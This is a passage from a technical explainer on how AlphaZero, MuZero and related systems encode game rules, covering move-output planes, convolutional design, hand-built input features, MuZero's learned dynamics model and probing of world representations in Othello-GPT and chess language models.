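Many of the outputs are illegal in every position. For example, a queen-type move seven squares to the right from h1 would leave the board. Only 1,456 of the 3,584 queen-type entries and 336 of the 512 knight entries end on the board. Only pawns on the second-to-last row can promote, which leaves 66 of the 576 underpromotions. This means 1,858 of the 4,672 outputs correspond to a move that could ever occur, and the rest are included to keep the layout regular.

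Shogi needs even larger arrays. Its input includes 14 piece types for each player, counting promoted pieces separately, and counts of the captured pieces each player holds. Its output includes seven planes for dropping those pieces back onto the board.

| Game | Input | Output | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 19 × 19 × 17 | Flat list | 362 |
| Chess | 8 × 8 × 119 | 8 × 8 × 73 | 4,672 |
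| Shogi | 9 × 9 × 362 | 9 × 9 × 139 | 11,259 |

In the AlphaZero paper, shogi has 362 input planes, and 139 planes encode its moves. The October 2026 version of Plaat's textbook instead gives the 139 planes as input.

### Whether the output planes reveal how the pieces move

chrisw objected that AlphaZero's training targets let information about movement into the network. The layout of the output might seem to do the same before training even begins. Designers who set aside eight planes for knight jumps must know that some piece jumps that way.

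The layout doesn't show how each type of piece moves, because every square has all 73 entries whether it holds a pawn, a bishop or nothing. Klein describes the list as the moves of a "superpiece" that combines a queen and a knight. Someone who saw only this list could conclude that no piece jumps three squares up and one across, but couldn't learn how a rook's moves differ from a bishop's, that pieces block each other, or that a pawn captures diagonally.

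The labels also exist only in the program's code. In an untrained network, plane 64 is a set of outputs computed with random weights. It comes to represent "two up, one left" because the training targets assign probability to it when the search favors that jump. The network therefore learns which piece makes which move from the targets, as chrisw said.

The layout also helps the network because each plane collects the same movement from every square. The network can use one set of weights for the whole plane, so what it learns about a jump from g1 carries over to the same jump from d4. DeepMind tested how much this matters by replacing the planes with a flat list of moves (a1 to b1, a1 to c1 and so on) for chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues report that the final result was "almost identical although training was slightly slower". Klein suggests that the planes speed up training because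 the network can first learn roughly which piece to move, and then where to put it.

AlphaZero's strength evidently didn't depend on arranging moves by direction and distance, although Silver and colleagues give no figures for the comparison. The test doesn't show whether it matters which moves are on the list. Klein puts a flat list for chess at under 2,000 entries, few enough that it would leave out moves no piece can make. The map that chrisw described has an entry for every pair of squares (64 × 64, or 4,096), so its layout would contain no information about how pieces move.

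### What the network's design assumes

The planes suit a particular kind of network. AlphaZero's is a convolutional network, a design that became popular for recognising images. Each layer applies a set of small filters to the board. A filter looks at a 3-by-3 patch, multiplies each number in the patch by a weight, and adds up the results. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, its output at row i and column j is

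h(i, j) = max(0, b + Σ w(a, c, k) × x(i + a, j + c, k))

where x is the input, k runs over all the planes, a and c run from −1 to 1, and b is a constant. The weights w are the same at every point of the board.

This design is based on the assumption that nearby points are the most relevant to each other and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. It also greatly reduces the number of weights. In AlphaGo Zero's first layer, each filter has 3 × 3 × 17 = 153 weights, and the 256 filters together have 39,168. If every output of that layer had its own weight for every input, the layer would need about 567 million.

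To count the liberties of a single stone, a filter could start from 4 and subtract 1 for each neighbouring stone. This works in the middle of the board, but at the edge, part of the filter's patch lies outside the board, where the program fills in zeros. A zero also means "no stone", so the filter would count four liberties for a lone stone in the corner, which has only two. Klein explains that AlphaGo's constant planes were included to prevent this blurring of the board's edge. With a plane of ones, the filter can count the neighbouring points on the board and subtract the stones from that number instead of from 4. AlphaGo Zero had no plane reserved for this purpose, but its network could create one for the next layer with a filter that gives the same positive output everywhere on the board.

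Information travels one point per layer, so the network needs more layers to detect larger patterns. Detecting that one end of a long group has run out of liberties takes several. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had 39 convolutional layers in its main stack, more than enough to cover the 18 steps from one side of the board to the other.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that Go fits this design unusually well, because its rules are the same all over the board and liberties depend on adjacent points. Chess fits less well, because a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting row and a queen can attack a king from the opposite corner of the board. The same kind of network still learned to play both games at a superhuman level, so the fit doesn't have to be close.

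AlphaGo Zero's strength depended heavily on its network architecture. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games to compare AlphaGo's older design with the new one. Switching to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, raised the rating by over 600 Elo. Merging the policy and value networks raised it by around 600 more. Neither change involves any knowledge of Go, but both were human design choices, not something learned through self-play.

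Another assumption is that the two players are interchangeable. The program presents every position from the point of view of the player to move. In chess, flipping the board from top to bottom and swapping the colours leaves the rules unchanged, so a network that learns to attack as White doesn't have to learn to do so again as Black. AlphaGo Zero's list of domain knowledge includes this use of symmetry. AlphaZero's list doesn't, although the program also orients the board this way, according to the description of its input. Perhaps the designers considered it part of the encoding.

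AlphaGo Zero used the rotations and reflections of the Go board during play as well as in training. Before each evaluation, the search picked one of the eight versions of the board at random, so that any bias the network had towards a particular corner tended to average out. AlphaZero dropped both uses, even for Go, and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. But AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go, compared with 4.9 million for its opponent. The extra games may have made up for the lack of symmetries, so the result doesn't show that the symmetries were worthless.

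### How much designed features add

DeepMind tested how much the extra planes helped AlphaGo's policy network. The network predicted 57.0% of human experts' moves with all its features and 55.7% with only the stones and the move history. DeepMind also found that small gains in accuracy led to large gains in playing strength.

The match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master is the best-known evidence that a program can play well without such features. Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, used the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it had AlphaGo's handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero won the match 89–11. In a separate tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and Master 4,858.

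Besides using the features, Master began its training with human games and still used random playouts to help judge positions. Any of these could account for the difference of 327 points, so the match doesn't show that the features made Master weaker. AlphaGo Zero didn't need the features to overtake Master, which it did after 40 days of training and 29 million games.

Game-specific input features seem to be more useful when there is less computing power. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, resembles AlphaZero in most respects but brings back inputs such as liberties and ladders. Its network also learns to predict two things specific to Go, the final score and which player will own each point at the end of the game. In comparison runs, these additions made learning more efficient, and so did several improvements that would work in other games.

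Czech and colleagues tested extra inputs for chess. They began with an encoding of 39 planes, which records the last eight moves instead of the last eight positions. They removed the move count and the colour plane, the latter because White usually has an advantage and the network might favour White regardless of the position. They added 15 planes, for a total of 52. The new planes show, among other things, how many pieces of each type the player has, the difference in these counts between the two sides, and which pieces are giving check. One plane shows whether the players' only bishops stand on squares of opposite colours.

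A program could calculate all of this from the original 39 planes, yet the new input added 96.7 ± 30.4 Elo. The network got better at estimating who would win, which makes sense because the new features mostly count material, while its accuracy at predicting moves hardly changed (58.63% to 58.67%). Separately, having the network predict the chances of a win, draw and loss, as well as the remaining length of the game, added 33.2 ± 19.0 Elo. Together, the two changes improved an AlphaZero-style program by up to 180 Elo in chess and by less in two chess variants.

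Czech and colleagues describe the bishop plane as following from the rules of chess. The rules determine when it applies, but the choice to include it reflects players' experience that endgames with opposite-coloured bishops are often drawn. Czech and colleagues trained their networks on more than a million games by strong human players. A network that learned from self-play might gain more or less from the same inputs.

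The largest effect comes from WallGo, a new game played on a 7-by-7 board. On each turn, a player moves a stone up to two steps and then builds a wall next to it, and the player who encloses more territory wins. In *WallZero*, Chen, Arjonilla and colleagues (2026) trained four AlphaZero-style agents on the game, each with more input planes than the last. All four trained for the same amount of time, and each pair played 1,000 games.

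| Input | Planes | Average win rate against the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Stones, walls and player to move | 8 | 10.65% |
| Adding territory | 11 | 27.05% |
| Adding reachable squares | 13 | 79.43% |
| Adding four steps of history | 49 | 82.87% |

These figures are for games that start from an empty board, but games that start with four stones in place gave nearly the same results. Most of the improvement came from two planes, one per player, marking the squares that player's stones could reach in one turn. These planes follow from the rules, but they are also closely tied to the game's strategy. Chen and colleagues analysed their agent's play and named control of reachable squares as one of its two main strategies.

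The WallGo agent's output has an entry for each combination of a starting square, one of 13 destinations within two steps, and one of four walls. Unlike chess, WallGo has only one kind of stone, so the output's layout shows how far every piece can move. It doesn't show how walls and other stones affect that movement.

The networks in this comparison were tiny, with a single residual block. A network has to trace paths of up to two steps around walls and stones to find the reachable squares, and one block leaves few layers for that. A deeper network might learn to do it without help. Chen and colleagues later trained a ten-block network, which won all eight of its games against two professional Go players, but they gave it the full set of features and didn't test it without them.

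## How MuZero plans without a rule simulator

AlphaZero can look ahead only because its programmers gave it a simulator. For many practical problems, such as controlling a robot, nobody has a perfect one. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model of its game from experience and searches with that instead. The paper reports that MuZero plays Go, chess and shogi "without any knowledge of the game rules", and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) likewise describes it as planning where the rules are unknown.

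Most of MuZero's search runs without a rule simulator, but the program still depends on hand-written code that lists the legal moves in the actual position, carries out the chosen move and reports the result.

### Three networks

MuZero divides the work of AlphaZero's network among three networks, which train together:

s⁰ = h(o)

sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The representation network h turns o, the encoded position and its history, into a latent state s⁰, an array of numbers that stands in for the board. The dynamics network g takes a latent state and a move a, and computes the next latent state. The prediction network f gives a policy and a value for any latent state, much as AlphaZero's network does for a position. The superscripts count moves since the actual position, so s³ is the latent state after three simulated moves, which the program reaches without computing the resulting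 board position.

In chess, a latent state is a stack of 256 planes, each 8 by 8, for a total of 16,384 numbers. Schrittwieser and colleagues don't assign a meaning to any of these numbers, and nothing requires them to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

The dynamics network receives each move as one or more planes of the same size. In Go, one plane has a 1 at the point where the player puts a stone, and a pass is a plane of zeros. Chess moves use eight planes. One marks the starting square, one marks the destination, one shows whether the destination is on the board, and five show the type of promotion, if any. MuZero needs the third plane because its list of possible moves includes some that lead off the board.

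These planes encode the player's move but not its consequences. For castling, they presumably mark only the king's starting and ending squares, and for an *en passant* capture, only those of the capturing pawn. The dynamics network has to learn that a rook has also moved or that an enemy pawn has gone, if this matters for the game.

### Training five moves ahead

Suppose the training program picks the position before White's 20th move in a stored game. The representation network encodes that position. The dynamics network then applies the next five moves that the players actually made, one after another, without receiving any of the boards that resulted. This produces six latent states, s⁰ to s⁵, and the prediction network computes a policy and a value for each. For board games, the loss is

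l = Σₖ [(zₖ − vᵏ)² − πₖ·log pᵏ] + c‖θ‖²

where k runs from 0 to K = 5. Here πₖ is the search's recommendation k moves later in the stored game, and zₖ is the game's final result. The terms are those of AlphaZero's loss, added up over six positions instead of one. In video games, where players score points along the way, the dynamics network also predicts the points from each action, and the loss has a third term for that.

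If the dynamics network failed to represent a capture on the second move, the prediction network would probably make an error on the third, perhaps by recommending a move for the captured piece. Training would then adjust all three networks to reduce that error. MuZero learns how moves change the game only in this way, because no loss term compares a latent state with a board.

Schrittwieser and colleagues scaled down the contribution of the later steps to keep them from dominating training. They trained MuZero with a million updates per board game, each on a batch of 2,048 sequences.

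### One simulation in latent space

In an appendix, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero's learned model replaces the simulator in all three of its uses within the search tree: computing the next position, listing the moves and recognising the end of the game. In the earlier chess example, White can checkmate by taking the pawn on f7 with the queen, but the current simulation follows the inferior capture on e5.

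| Step | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| White's moves at the root | Simulator lists the legal ones | Game code lists the legal ones |
| Queen takes e5 | Simulator moves the queen and removes the pawn | Dynamics network computes s¹ from s⁰ and the move |
| End of the game | Simulator finds that Black can reply | No check |
| Evaluation | Network evaluates the new position | Prediction network evaluates s¹ |
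| Black's replies | Four legal moves, after masking | All 4,672 moves in the encoding |
| Backup | Value updates the averages on the path | Same |

MuZero stores each latent state in the search tree, so a simulation runs the dynamics and prediction networks at most once each. The amount of computation is of the same order as AlphaZero's.

Below the root, only low probabilities keep MuZero's search away from illegal moves. For board games, its selection formula has the same exploration constants as AlphaZero's. The factor written earlier as c_puct starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits, reaching about 1.27 after 400 visits to Black's position. An illegal reply that the search hasn't tried, with a probability of 0.001, then has

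U = 1.27 × 0.001 × √400 / (1 + 0) ≈ 0.025

The knight's capture of the queen has an average value close to 1 on the 0-to-1 scale that MuZero's search uses, so the search doesn't try the illegal move. If the illegal move had a probability of 0.05, its U would be 1.27 and the search would try it. The dynamics network would then compute a latent state for a position that can't arise.

According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, MuZero can search without masking illegal moves inside the tree because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. DeepMind's pseudocode, a Python outline of the program, shows how. In the copy that ipsec posted in *MuZero pseudocode*, the policy loss covers every move in the encoding, with a target of zero for each move that the search didn't visit. AlphaZero would play legal moves with or without a mask in the loss, but MuZero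 needs the unmasked loss because nothing else lowers the probabilities of illegal moves inside the tree.

A target of zero doesn't identify a move as illegal, though, because the search may also give no visits to a legal move that loses the game. AlphaZero's search always separates illegal moves from bad ones, while in MuZero's tree both are moves with low probability.

MuZero also has to learn to recognise the end of a game. In the example, AlphaZero could find the checkmate on f7 before any training, but an untrained MuZero could play it only by luck. The move is on the list of legal moves at the root, but nothing in the tree marks it as a win until the prediction network has learned to give such positions the right value.

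The search may continue past checkmate. The training program therefore treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same value however many moves the search adds.

### How well MuZero plays

MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Both agents ran 800 simulations per move, but MuZero used a smaller network for each evaluation, with 16 residual blocks to AlphaZero's 20.

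MuZero's advantage over AlphaZero at Go is no evidence that learned rules are better than exact ones. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that repeated use of the dynamics network adds useful computation. AlphaZero's network evaluates each position from scratch in 20 blocks. In MuZero, a latent state six moves deep in the search tree has passed through 112 blocks, 16 in the representation network and 96 in six applications of the dynamics network. This extra computation may make MuZero's evaluations of deep positions more accurate, regardless of how it models the rules.

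Longer searches were a more demanding test, because a small error in the model could grow with each simulated move and training covers only five moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero and AlphaZero up to ten seconds per move at Go, about a hundred times as long as the searches in training. MuZero kept pace at every time limit, even though AlphaZero had a perfect simulator. They didn't report the same comparison for chess or shogi, where a single move can change the position across the whole board.

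The same algorithm learned 57 Atari video games from the pictures on the screen and set new records for the mean and median score. Longer searches helped much less than in Go. Performance improved slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

### What remains built in

MuZero still has a legal-move mask at the root, so, like AlphaZero, it never plays an illegal move and never has to learn from a penalty or a forfeit that a move isn't allowed. Schrittwieser and colleagues disclose this in the appendix, explaining that the program can query the environment (the code that runs the actual game) at the root.

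Three functions in MuZero's pseudocode are placeholders, marked in comments as specific to the game: one lists the legal moves, one checks whether the game is over, and one produces the input planes. Training MuZero on chess requires writing all three, along with the code that carries out a move and returns the result. Together they make up much the same simulator that AlphaZero uses, but MuZero uses it less often. In a game lasting 100 moves, counting both players, AlphaZero's search can call the simulator up to 80,000 times, while MuZero calls it once per move, or 100 times.

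This makes MuZero more general. A human referee could replace the environment by listing the legal moves each turn and announcing the winner at the end, but couldn't set up tens of thousands of imaginary positions during a game. MuZero can therefore learn in settings where people can observe what happens but can't calculate it in advance. It still gets more help than a player who is given only the board and the final result.

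The designers also kept AlphaZero's encoding of positions and moves almost unchanged. The largest difference is in chess, where MuZero's input covers the last 100 positions instead of eight, "to allow correct prediction of draws". Schrittwieser and colleagues don't explain the number, but it matches the fifty-move rule, since fifty moves by each player make 100 positions.

AlphaZero needed less history than MuZero because its simulator updates the counts of repetitions and of moves without progress after every simulated move. MuZero has no simulator inside the search tree, so it can predict that a move five steps ahead will repeat a position from 30 moves ago only if its latent state carries some information about that earlier position.

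MuZero's latent state has a built-in layout. Its planes are the same size as the board, moves enter as marks on the same grid, and the networks use convolutional filters. MuZero therefore shares AlphaZero's built-in assumption that neighbouring points are closely related.

The pseudocode contains another rule, the order in which the players take turns. The value changes sign between the players, so backup depends on whose turn it is at each point in the tree. The program works this out from the list of moves made so far, without a network predicting it. It then adds the new value to positions where the same player is to move and subtracts it where the opponent is.

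The original code leaves this function nearly empty, but DeepMind later adapted the code for games with dice and other random events, and the new version describes what belongs there. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) explains in a comment that players alternate in backgammon, while the same player always moves in the sliding-tile game 2048. The programmer therefore supplies the turn order for each game.

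Players alternate turns in Go, chess and shogi, so MuZero can determine whose turn it is during a simulation by counting the moves. Counting is not enough in dots and boxes, a pencil-and-paper game in which a player who completes a box gets another turn. The program would have to replay the simulated moves under the actual rules, or a network would have to learn to predict whose turn it is. The published outline of MuZero includes neither method.

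The pseudocode also has settings that differ from game to game.

| Game | Possible moves | Maximum length of a game | Exploration noise (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 362 | 722 | 0.03 |
| Chess | 4,672 | 512 | 0.3 |
| Shogi | 11,259 | 512 | 0.15 |
| Atari games | 18 | 27,000 | 0.25 |

The noise settings for the board games are the same as AlphaZero's. The program also starts with the range of board game results, −1 to 1, although according to a comment this isn't strictly necessary.

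The phrase "without any knowledge of the game rules" is therefore accurate for the search below the root, apart from the turn order, but not for the agent as a whole. People who know the rules wrote the environment, the encoding and several of the settings.

### Whether the model has to represent the board

MuZero's learned model replaces the simulator, but it doesn't have to match the rules of the actual game. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

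Two positions from noughts and crosses show why. It is X's turn in both.

```
Position A      Position B

  X O X           O X X
  X O O           X O O
  O X .           O X .
```

In tic-tac-toe positions A and B, the same square is left, X must take it, and the game ends in a draw. The correct value for both positions is 0, and the correct policy gives the last square a probability of 1. If the representation network produced the same latent state for A and B, every prediction used in MuZero's loss could still be right. But the top-left corner holds an X in one position and an O in the other, and nobody could tell from the shared latent state which position was on the board.

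Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a theory of models like this. Take any policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each position. For a game without chance, and without discounting of later rewards, the Bellman update of v is

(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) × [r(s, a) + v(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the reward for making move a in position s, and s′ is the position that follows. The update scores a position by looking one move ahead and averaging over the moves that the policy might choose. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them.

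The more policies and functions the sets include, the fewer models qualify. If the sets include every policy and every function, only an exact model of the environment qualifies. In the noughts-and-crosses example, a function that gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 2 would rule out a model that confuses them.

But no player needs such a function. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), required only that a model give the correct value for each policy, meaning the rewards the policy would actually earn in the long run. A model that merges A and B passes this test, because every policy draws from both. Grimm and colleagues proved that many models can pass even when the test covers all possible policies, and that the best policy according to any of them is also the best in the real environment. A model can thus support perfect play while getting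 irrelevant features of the environment completely wrong. Grimm and colleagues compare such features to the background of an image.

They also showed that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss lowers an upper limit on a model's error in this test. The theory covers a single decision-maker rather than two opponents. It describes what information a model can safely leave out, but a trained network may still keep that information.

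In chess, most features of the board matter in some possible continuation, so how much a model can leave out depends on which continuations it has to predict correctly. In the earlier position, White can checkmate on f7 whether Black's a-pawn is on a7 or a6. If White always plays the checkmate, the model never needs to represent where the pawn is.

If White overlooks the checkmate, the position of Black's a-pawn matters. With the pawn on a6, Black can attack White's bishop by advancing the b-pawn to b5, where the a-pawn protects it. If the a-pawn is still on a7, the bishop can capture the b-pawn. A model that has to give correct values for weak players as well as strong ones has to distinguish the two positions.

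In some systems, though, learning to predict results does recover the full state. Tian, Zhang and colleagues studied one such class in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026). These systems follow linear equations with random noise, and the controller tries to keep a running cost low using only partial, noisy measurements. They proved that a method resembling MuZero's, which learns by predicting costs, finds a nearly optimal controller from a limited amount of data. The learned latent state matches the best possible estimate of the true state, apart from a change of coordinates. They assume, among other things, that every part of the state eventually affects the cost, so the method can't predict costs well if it ignores any part.

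Tian and colleagues also found that if the model learns by predicting only one step ahead, its coordinates may not line up from one step to the next. Predicting several steps could prevent this, and MuZero predicts five. Chess is far from linear, so the proof doesn't apply to it, but it suggests that value-based training tends to preserve whatever affects the outcome.

### What researchers found in the latent states

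de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, examined a case simple enough to draw. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Two numbers describe its situation completely, its position and its velocity. They trained a MuZero agent with latent states of only four numbers, then plotted the latent states for the whole range of positions and velocities.

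The plot showed a bent and stretched but largely intact copy of the original two-dimensional grid. It also grouped situations by value, so two points with nearly the same position and velocity were far apart if the car needed a long manoeuvre to get from one to the other. The representation network received the position and velocity as input, so it only had to preserve them, not discover them, but the loss didn't require it to preserve so much.

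de Vries and colleagues then compared two ways of following the car through a successful run. They encoded every actual situation with the representation network, and they separately encoded only the first one and let the dynamics network compute the rest. The two series of latent states should describe the same run, but they diverged into different regions of the plot. The same situation thus had one latent state when the agent observed it and another when the agent predicted it. A rule simulator has no such problem, because a position that it computes is identical to the one that would appear on the board.

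One proposed addition to MuZero's loss penalises the distance between the predicted and observed latent states. Another trains a decoder network to reconstruct the observation from the latent state. More recently, *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) introduced COMET, which divides the latent state into separate slots for objects. All three changes build in some structure that MuZero's designers had left to training.

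Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero agents on 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins) and three Atari games. These agents were much smaller than DeepMind's, with three residual blocks and 16 simulations per move during training for the board games. To study the board games, they used a decoder that converts a latent state back into a board, which shows how well the dynamics network keeps track of the stones.

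The reconstructed boards were accurate for the positions the agent actually faced late in training. They stayed reliable for a few simulated moves but became blurry by 20 moves. Over whole games, the predicted boards still followed the course of the real ones, much more closely than in the Atari games. Guei and colleagues conclude that the dynamics network "effectively learns the game rules".

This result comes partly from the method. The decoder was trained alongside the other networks and its errors were part of the same loss, so training rewarded latent states from which the decoder could recover the board. Ordinary MuZero training does not. When Guei and colleagues gave the decoder's errors less weight than the standard setting in Go, the reconstructions contained misplaced stones around a *ko*, a situation in which the players could recapture the same stone forever. Either the latent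 states had lost that detail or the decoder had not learned to read them as well.

The decoder doesn't seem to have changed how well the agents play. Agents with a decoder were rated 1,089 at Go and 1,049 at Gomoku, against 1,000 for agents without one. But when Guei and colleagues varied the settings for the additional losses in Go, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear pattern, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

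### How the search copes with errors

Guei and colleagues also decoded the latent states in a Gomoku search tree. The decoded boards were clear for legal positions but blurry when the search placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after a player had won. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. White's line didn't count under the rules, and the network's value hardly changed. Values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, so the agent had learned that a finished game's result doesn't change, even though no code in the tree enforced this.

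Near the end of a game, MuZero's search often explores moves beyond the point where the game would be over. These moves take up a larger share of the search tree as the win approaches. Their share also grows with the number of simulations, because the search runs out of valid moves to explore.

Guei and colleagues attribute the agents' ability to play well despite these errors to averaging in the search. A move's score is the average over all the positions below it, so overestimates can cancel underestimates. They tested this by averaging the values of 1, 15 or 30 successive latent states and comparing these averages with the values that the same agent gives to the actual positions. These lengths correspond to the average depth of trees with 1, 400 and over 10,000 simulations. In Go, the differences were much smaller for the longer averages. In Gomoku, they levelled off at around 0.2 instead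 of growing indefinitely.

This comparison measures whether the agent's predicted and observed values agree, but they could both be wrong in the same way. Averaging also helps only when some errors are too high and others too low. If the model consistently overrates one kind of position, a larger search tree repeats the mistake. In the Atari game Pong, averaging over more steps made no significant difference, and Guei and colleagues infer that the errors tend to go in one direction, though within limits.

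Larger searches made the Go and Gomoku agents stronger, which fits DeepMind's result for full-size Go. In the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once simulations reached the thousands. Board games may have the advantage because they look simple. A Go position consists of stones on fixed points, while an Atari screen has small moving objects that the decoder often failed to reproduce.

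### Moves the agent rarely makes

A chess simulator computes the position after a foolish queen sacrifice as accurately as the position after the best move. A model that learns from an agent's own games may be unreliable for bad moves, because those games contain far more examples of sensible ones.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's learned model on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. The researchers trained 20 or 30 agents for each task. They took a series of actions in the real environment from a given situation, added up the rewards, and compared the total with the model's prediction for the same actions.

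The predictions were almost perfect for short series of actions and got worse as the series grew longer, even for actions the agent would choose. They were also worse for actions the agent was less likely to choose. At least in the pole and landing tasks, models from early in training gave poor estimates for the better policies that the same agent developed later. He et al. conclude that MuZero's models aren't value equivalent, although they are trained to be.

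They then searched with the model after replacing the policy's probabilities with equal ones, so that the search would explore all actions freely. This worked with an exact simulator, but with the learned model it worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. The learned policy normally prevents such failures by keeping the search close to actions that the agent often takes, for which the model is more accurate. In MuZero, the policy therefore helps the search avoid the model's errors, as well as saving time by directing it towards promising moves as in AlphaZero.

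This test was harsher than normal play because, to isolate the model, He and colleagues replaced the value estimates with random series of actions inside the model, which takes the search into the situations the model predicts worst. They also didn't test any board games. Their measure wouldn't transfer easily to one, since every move in chess or Go earns a reward of zero until the last, and a model could predict those zeros perfectly without tracking the pieces.

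The closest evidence for board games comes from Guei and colleagues, who ran their final Go and Gomoku agents on games from the start of training, when play was still poor. The agents' predictions were generally less accurate than for recent games, and the decoded boards showed several blurry stones in the wrong places. A rule simulator would have been equally accurate on both sets of games.

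## Systems that must work out the board or the rules for themselves

MuZero has to predict where a move leads, but it still receives the whole board before each real move. Researchers have also trained networks on lists of players' moves without ever showing them a board. More recently, they have had language models write a simulator from a description of a game. These last two kinds of system are useful for comparison because each lacks something that AlphaZero's designers supplied, though neither kind is an AlphaZero-style agent and several of the systems don't try to win.

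### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more enemy discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The player then flips the trapped discs. A list of past moves directly shows which squares are occupied but not who owns them, because a disc can change colour many times.

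Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves alone. A language model is a network that reads a sequence of symbols and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. Here there are 60 symbols, one for each square except the four in the centre. A move to A4 enters the network as 4 and a move to H6 as 58. The network starts with random weights, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours, that the board has eight rows, or that there are two colours.

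Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on games from a set of about 140,000 championship games. In a random game every legal move is equally likely, so the best possible prediction gives each legal move the same probability and illegal moves none. On games it hadn't seen, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The championship version made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

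The network could have memorised its training games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on the ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

The rules of Othello reached Othello-GPT through its training data. A program that applies the rules generated millions of random legal games, which served as examples of legal play, much as the search probabilities do in AlphaZero's training. But AlphaZero's network receives the board position with each example, while Othello-GPT receives only the moves that led to it.

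### Finding a board inside the network

Li and colleagues used probes to find out whether Othello-GPT keeps track of the discs. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. Each layer of Othello-GPT produces 512 numbers per move. They replayed each game to get the true board, then trained probes to predict from those 512 numbers whether each square was black, white or empty.

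Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of Othello-GPT's activations, were wrong about more than 20% of squares in every layer. Probes with an extra layer of their own were wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so most of the information must come from what Othello-GPT had learned, not from the more powerful probe working out the board by itself.

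A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes do work if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Accuracy at the best layer rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

The change of labels matters because the players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" one move later. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine that label with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum can do that because the answer reverses with the turn. Othello-GPT learned through training to represent the board from the point of view of the player to move, whereas AlphaZero's designers built that point of view into its input.

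### Editing the internal board

A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but the network might not use it to choose moves. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal representation of the board and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

Suppose it is Black's turn, and a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square. Black can play on the empty square because the white disc would then lie between two black ones. If the white disc were black, that move would flip nothing in the row and would be illegal unless it flipped discs in another direction. The experiment makes this change inside the network and leaves the list of moves unchanged.

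Li and colleagues ran the network up to a middle layer and gradually adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the edited board. They repeated the adjustment at every later layer, because information about the original board would otherwise get through. They then took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

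Over 1,000 positions, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it, judged against the changed board. Each wrong move counts twice, once as an illegal move and once for the legal move it displaced, so an average of 0.12 means about six wrong moves per hundred positions. The method worked even better on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, averaging 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The network can't have memorised replies to these positions, so they are stronger evidence that it works out legal moves from its internal board.

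Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with simpler edits. They took the direction in the activations that their probe associated with "mine", "yours" or "empty", multiplied it by a constant and added it at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

Here, x is the list of 512 activations, p is the direction, and α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, and erasing one left 0.02.

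### A chess network trained on game records

Othello has one kind of piece, and Othello-GPT's best results came from random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tried the same approach on chess, with 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The network reads a game as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. It has to learn even that "Nf3" is one move. The notation helps by giving the type of piece that moves and the square it lands on, but it usually omits the starting square.

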